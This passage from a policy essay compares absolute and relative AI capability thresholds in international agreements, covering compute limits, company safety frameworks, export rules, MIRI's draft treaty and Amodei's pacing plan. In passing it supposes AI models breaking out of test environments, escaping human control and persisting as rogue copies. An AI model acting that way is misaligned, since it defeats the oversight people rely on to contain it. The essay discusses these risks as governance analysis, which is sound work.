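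They also reply that a country can keep its lead without going as fast as possible. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. This works only while China depends on copying. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* adds that the United States would have to make a serious effort to secure similar restraint from China.

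The hardest part is deciding what to offer in return. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to win a deal that binds both sides. The lead would then be something to bargain with, and members who insisted on keeping it whatever China agreed to would have little to offer.

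A lead held by one member may also worry the others. Davidson, a senior researcher at Forethought, expects superintelligence to be developed under American jurisdiction and thinks it could give the United States as much as 99% of world economic output. By default, American allies would be left far behind. He advises countries such as Britain and Japan to help the United States compete with China in exchange for continued access to the best American AI and military technology. Without that access, the gap between them and the United States could become larger than the gap between the United States and China is today.

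## How rules and agreements set the threshold

Governments and companies have written both absolute and relative capability thresholds into rules, mostly for developers they can inspect or fine. Members of an agreement could use these rules to judge a country outside it, but that country would not have to give them any information about its AI.

### Limits on computing power

The simplest absolute threshold is a set number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test their models for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

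A compute threshold such as 10^25 operations is a proxy for capability, not the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. Compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Members can also estimate a non-party's chip purchases and data-centre electricity use without its consent.

Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as training methods improve. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took more than six times the European limit of 10^25 operations and training Kimi K2.5 took just under 60% of it, although the two models are about equally capable. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will be about as good as one trained with nearly 8 × 10^25 in 2026. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10^25 operations, without changing what that much compute can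 achieve.

Regulators could lower the limit as fast as methods improve, halving it about every eight months. After two years it would be 1.25 × 10^24. But a lower limit would apply to more developers, most of them harmless, and would eventually include university departments.

The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act, and it can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. The Act also defines the capabilities it covers as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The fixed threshold is therefore a proxy for a relative standard, and if nobody updates it, it will eventually cover models far behind the frontier.

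Limits on training compute also miss non-parties that get a model from someone else, for example by downloading or stealing it, instead of training their own.

### Testing what a model can do

Members could base the threshold on capability itself. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that American law should start with compute thresholds, reviewed at least once a year, and eventually switch to capability thresholds, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

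Capability tests are hardest to run on the systems members most want to test. If a non-party's laboratory has published a model's weights, members can run it on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If the laboratory only sells access, members can test the model as customers until it closes their accounts. If it keeps the model private, they can't test it at all. If a laboratory finishes a model in January, uses it internally and publishes the weights in June, members can't test it until five months after the non-party's government could have begun using it.

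Even a developer can struggle to tell whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites Anthropic's admission that this takes longer to determine as a model gets closer to the threshold. Anyone who relies on another company's public claims has less evidence, since the company may exaggerate or use tests whose results nobody else can compare.

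A non-party might accept some checks without joining the agreement. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. But in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Until verification improves, members may best forecast what a private foreign model can do by testing their own companies' models. If a non-party is usually six months behind the leaders, its models in July can probably do about what the leaders' models could do in January.

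### Company policies that look at competitors

Several AI companies include a relative threshold in their safety policies. They consider marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what existing systems and tools, including competitors' models, already make possible. If a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards, a company may decide that its own safeguards no longer achieve much and relax them.

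By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors.

| Company | What its 2025 framework allowed or measured |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could "adjust accordingly" its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
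| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | It considers uplift beyond current tools, "including currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon | It looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

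Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm what the other developer had done and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened this clause in October 2024, and by April 2025 the other five companies had adopted their own clauses.

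It is unclear how many of the six clauses still stand in late 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Competitors' behaviour therefore still affects which measures Anthropic takes. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a sentence saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

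### A moving line in American export law

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

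The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to keep an advantage. Once a foreign buyer can download an equally good model, refusing to export a closed one no longer protects that advantage. But the exemption also let foreign developers affect which models the American control covered. If a Chinese company had published a downloadable model better than a controlled American one, the American model would have become exempt, regardless of how much either model could help someone misuse a virus.

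A country whose export control restricts only closed models stronger than the best open-weight model would need a separate rule for judging danger. For example, if the best open-weight model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the country should be stockpiling supplies for a biological attack, but the export control would still allow weaker closed models to be shared.

### How small steps can cross a fixed line

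The strongest objection to a moving threshold is that each release can raise the limit for the next. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores at most two points higher than the best one already available. The best available model scores 91, and models become dangerous at 100. Developers could then release models that score 93, 95, 97, 99 and 101, all within the rule, even though the last one is dangerous.

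Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Suppose a careful company blocks 95% of dangerous requests and its least careful competitor blocks 40%. The careful company could drop to blocking 41% and still be "more protective" than its competitor. OpenAI's other conditions might prevent this, but only if OpenAI correctly judges the effect on overall risk. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off a rapid decline across the industry. They also describe a slower "boiling frog" version, in which every company makes a small, defensible change and nobody assesses the combined effect.

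The usual reply is that refusing to provide what is already available prevents little harm. A criminal whom one model refuses to help will use another, while honest customers lose a useful service. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. Members of an agreement could also apply it to a country outside the agreement, since they would gain almost nothing by punishing that country for publishing a model that can do no more than models released elsewhere a month earlier.

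This reply holds only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues point out that a criminal may not know which model is the riskiest, may struggle to run it, or may get more from two models together than from either alone. A closed model behind a simple website might give an attacker more practical help than a stronger open-weight model that needs eight expensive chips.

The reply is also much weaker for accidents, because accidents become more frequent as more people use unsafe models. If each poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of twenty unrelated models escapes is about 18%. Each model adds to the risk, so the existence of the other nineteen does not excuse any of the developers.

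Williams and colleagues compare this to a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that the miner would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable, because accepting that argument would leave nobody responsible.

Companies can measure marginal risk without letting accepted risk ratchet upward if they keep the baseline fixed. OpenAI's biological threshold does this with its 2021 baseline, so five small increases in risk count as much as one large increase. European transport regulators use a baseline that becomes stricter over time. Under their principle of "globally at least as good", a new system may not be more dangerous than the best existing one, so each improvement in safety becomes the minimum for later systems. An AI rule of this kind would compare a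 company's safeguards with those of its most careful competitor.

The arguments for absolute and relative thresholds can both be right because they address different questions. Members can use a relative threshold to decide whether to block a particular model, since that decision depends on what people can already get. But they still need an absolute threshold to judge when everything available, taken together, has become too dangerous.

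### Weakest links and best shots

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explains why some problems need every country's cooperation and others need only one country's effort. Eradicating smallpox was a "weakest link" problem, because the disease could spread back to every other country as long as it circulated in one. The last natural case of the deadlier strain occurred in Bangladesh, after most of the world was already free of smallpox. Deflecting an asteroid would be a "best shot" problem, because one country's success would protect everyone, whatever the others did.

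An absolute threshold suits weakest-link problems. If any one country could let someone release a deadly virus, restraint by every other country may achieve nothing. A relative threshold suits best-shot problems, where everyone relies on the most capable country to build a defence that protects them all.

The match is only partial. Writing a repair for widely used software is a best-shot problem because one good team is enough, but each hospital and water company has to install the repair for itself, so installation is not a best-shot problem. Similarly, one laboratory can design a vaccine, but an outbreak can continue wherever people don't get it.

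Rogue AI copies fit neither type well. How fast they disappear depends on the combined efforts of many countries, which Barrett would call an aggregate-effort problem. One country with no defenders can keep a population of copies alive, and each additional one makes that population larger. Military rivalry doesn't fit either type. An American missile defence may protect Japan, but it doesn't protect China and may frighten it. Members can reasonably use a relative threshold for military rivalry even though no leading country's best effort would keep everyone safe.

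Not every country is a possible weak link for every danger. Leicht, in his interview with Singer, says that if even one major developer defects from an agreement to slow down, almost as much risk remains. His point is about major developers. A country with a few hundred chips can't undo an agreement about superintelligence today, though it could host someone who makes a virus. As training gets cheaper, more countries become capable of undoing such an agreement.

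Barrett's distinction also affects how members treat an outsider. Weak links are often too poor to do better, and rich countries paid for much of the smallpox campaign in poor ones. Members could likewise pay for DNA screening abroad. In a best-shot problem, members have to make sure that the leader does the work and shares the result, and they have no reason to press the outsider.

### A cap for everyone or a lead to spend

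The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats superintelligence as a weakest-link problem. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, and training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as many operations as the cap would allow.

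The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training and let a technical body lower the cap. Without these measures, developers could train increasingly capable models within the cap. If training efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year, they could match Kimi K2.5 within the cap about 20 months after the model's release. But a country outside the agreement would be free to continue the research, and any better method it published would also help people in member states cheat.

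Suppose a country outside the agreement trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. The run exceeds the agreement's cap, so members might respond with sanctions. Yet the model would probably be worse than Kimi K2.5, which anyone can already download, so its marginal risk would be close to zero. The argument for acting is that a country that can do one such run can do a larger one, and members who have halted have no stronger systems to contain the resulting model.

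Amodei would rely more on a lead. In the first step of his September plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In the second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and a slower pace. In the third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei has committed Anthropic to the first step, and says companies don't have to take the steps strictly in order.

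Amodei wants fixed thresholds for the leaders' own models. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises his idea of capability "checkpoints". For example, a model that can break out of common test environments would need certified alignment before release, meaning evidence that it pursues the aims its developer intended. Amodei considers limits on compute easier to game. According to Parekh's December summary, he went further in November and proposed that a government agency should be able to stop a company from training a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

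Amodei's limit on the slowdown is relative, though. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei would lengthen that lead with export controls and action against smuggling, distillation and theft of model weights.

A fixed checkpoint and a limited lead can conflict. Suppose a model reaches a checkpoint, its developer needs nine months to prove it safe, and China is six months behind. The checkpoint then requires a wait three months longer than the lead allows. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by arguing, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument supports a nine-month wait better than a five-year one.

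In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that getting the risk very low is likely to take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate, with MIRI's draft as one possible model. If China insisted on racing, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which is a relative threshold.

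Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors. In Lifland's model, applying this to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. If China didn't slow down as well, the longer delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Lifland would still make the waiting period longer. He also prefers caps on how much compute a company can use for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds, partly because the science of assessing risk is so immature that people would dispute which models to block.

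Other critics think any slowdown is a mistake. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that open weights, where China already leads, are incompatible with checks before release and with an owner who can withdraw a model. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. If American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese companies would largely decide how capable a model other countries outside the agreement could download. But Parrack doubts that pacing would slow the United States much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay.

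Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the person proposing the plan. Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This matters especially for a relative threshold, because someone has to estimate how far behind China is, and a company that profits from staying ahead should not be the only one making that estimate.

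China has so far refused, and its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. For now, China would be outside both arrangements. MIRI's draft would fail without China, because the coalition needs it as a leader. China's absence would also limit how far the democracies could slow down under Amodei's plan.

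On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Measuring against human ability instead of a competitor's model avoids the ratchet. But Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders specified no government role or means of enforcement, so it is unclear what would happen to a country that ignored the limits.

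### A fixed alarm that can go off early

Members can combine the two thresholds by using a fixed capability to decide what they prepare for and the lag to decide when they start. The alarm goes off before the leaders reach the capability if the lag alone would not give defenders enough time:

months of early warning needed = time the defence needs − lag

Suppose members are worried about AI that can break into the control systems of water companies without human help. They test models in simulated networks and find that a model needs to score 100 points on their scale to succeed reliably. Their water companies need 12 months to replace old equipment and install fixes. The leaders' models score 90 and gain a point a month, and a non-party is six months behind.

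The leaders' models will reach 100, the level at which they become dangerous, in ten months, and the non-party's models will reach it in sixteen. If members wait until the leaders' models reach 100, the water companies will have only six of the twelve months they need to prepare. The alarm therefore has to go off when the leaders' models reach 94, which will happen in four months, a year before the non-party's models become dangerous.

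The level changes with the lag and with the speed of progress:

| Lag | Leaders' progress | Level at which the alarm goes off | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 point a month | 100 | In 10 months |
| 6 months | 1 point a month | 94 | In 4 months |
| 4 months | 1 point a month | 92 | In 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 points a month | 88 | A month ago |

When progress doubles, the members are already a month late, even though the non-party is now twice as far behind in points. They could make up the month by paying for more engineers or by persuading developers to delay the release of open-weight models. These dates are all estimates, so members should also add a margin. If the true lag might be two months shorter than they think, they should use 92 instead of 94.

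An alarm about a non-party's capabilities should lead members to start defensive work, not impose sanctions. A country whose models will be able to attack water systems in a year has done nothing wrong yet, and the defences will also protect against everyone else who will have the same models. Members would pressure the non-party only if the defences could not be ready in time, and mainly to gain the months needed to finish them.

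Members should raise the line above 100 only after the new equipment has withstood attacks by stronger models in realistic exercises. A new open-weight model at 103 would not be a reason to raise it. Tying the line to tested defences rather than to competitors' releases prevents the ratchet.

The same rule gives very different dates for other harms. If defences against an engineered virus take three years, members would have to start on them two and a half years before the leaders' models can help make such a virus. For models that can help novices, that date has probably passed. If no defence against a misaligned superintelligence would work, no warning is early enough, and members can only try to prevent anyone from building one. The rule doesn't apply to a military balance, which has no fixed level, so members have to keep comparing forces.

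The rule also depends on the leaders continuing to advance, because the warning comes from their models. If the members of an agreement halt at 92, their models never reach 94 and they never get the warning, while the non-party continues towards 100. Members would instead have to track the non-party's level and start work when it reaches 88, a year before it becomes dangerous. If the non-party's best models are private, members would have to estimate its level from its chips and its last public release, and start earlier still to allow for error.
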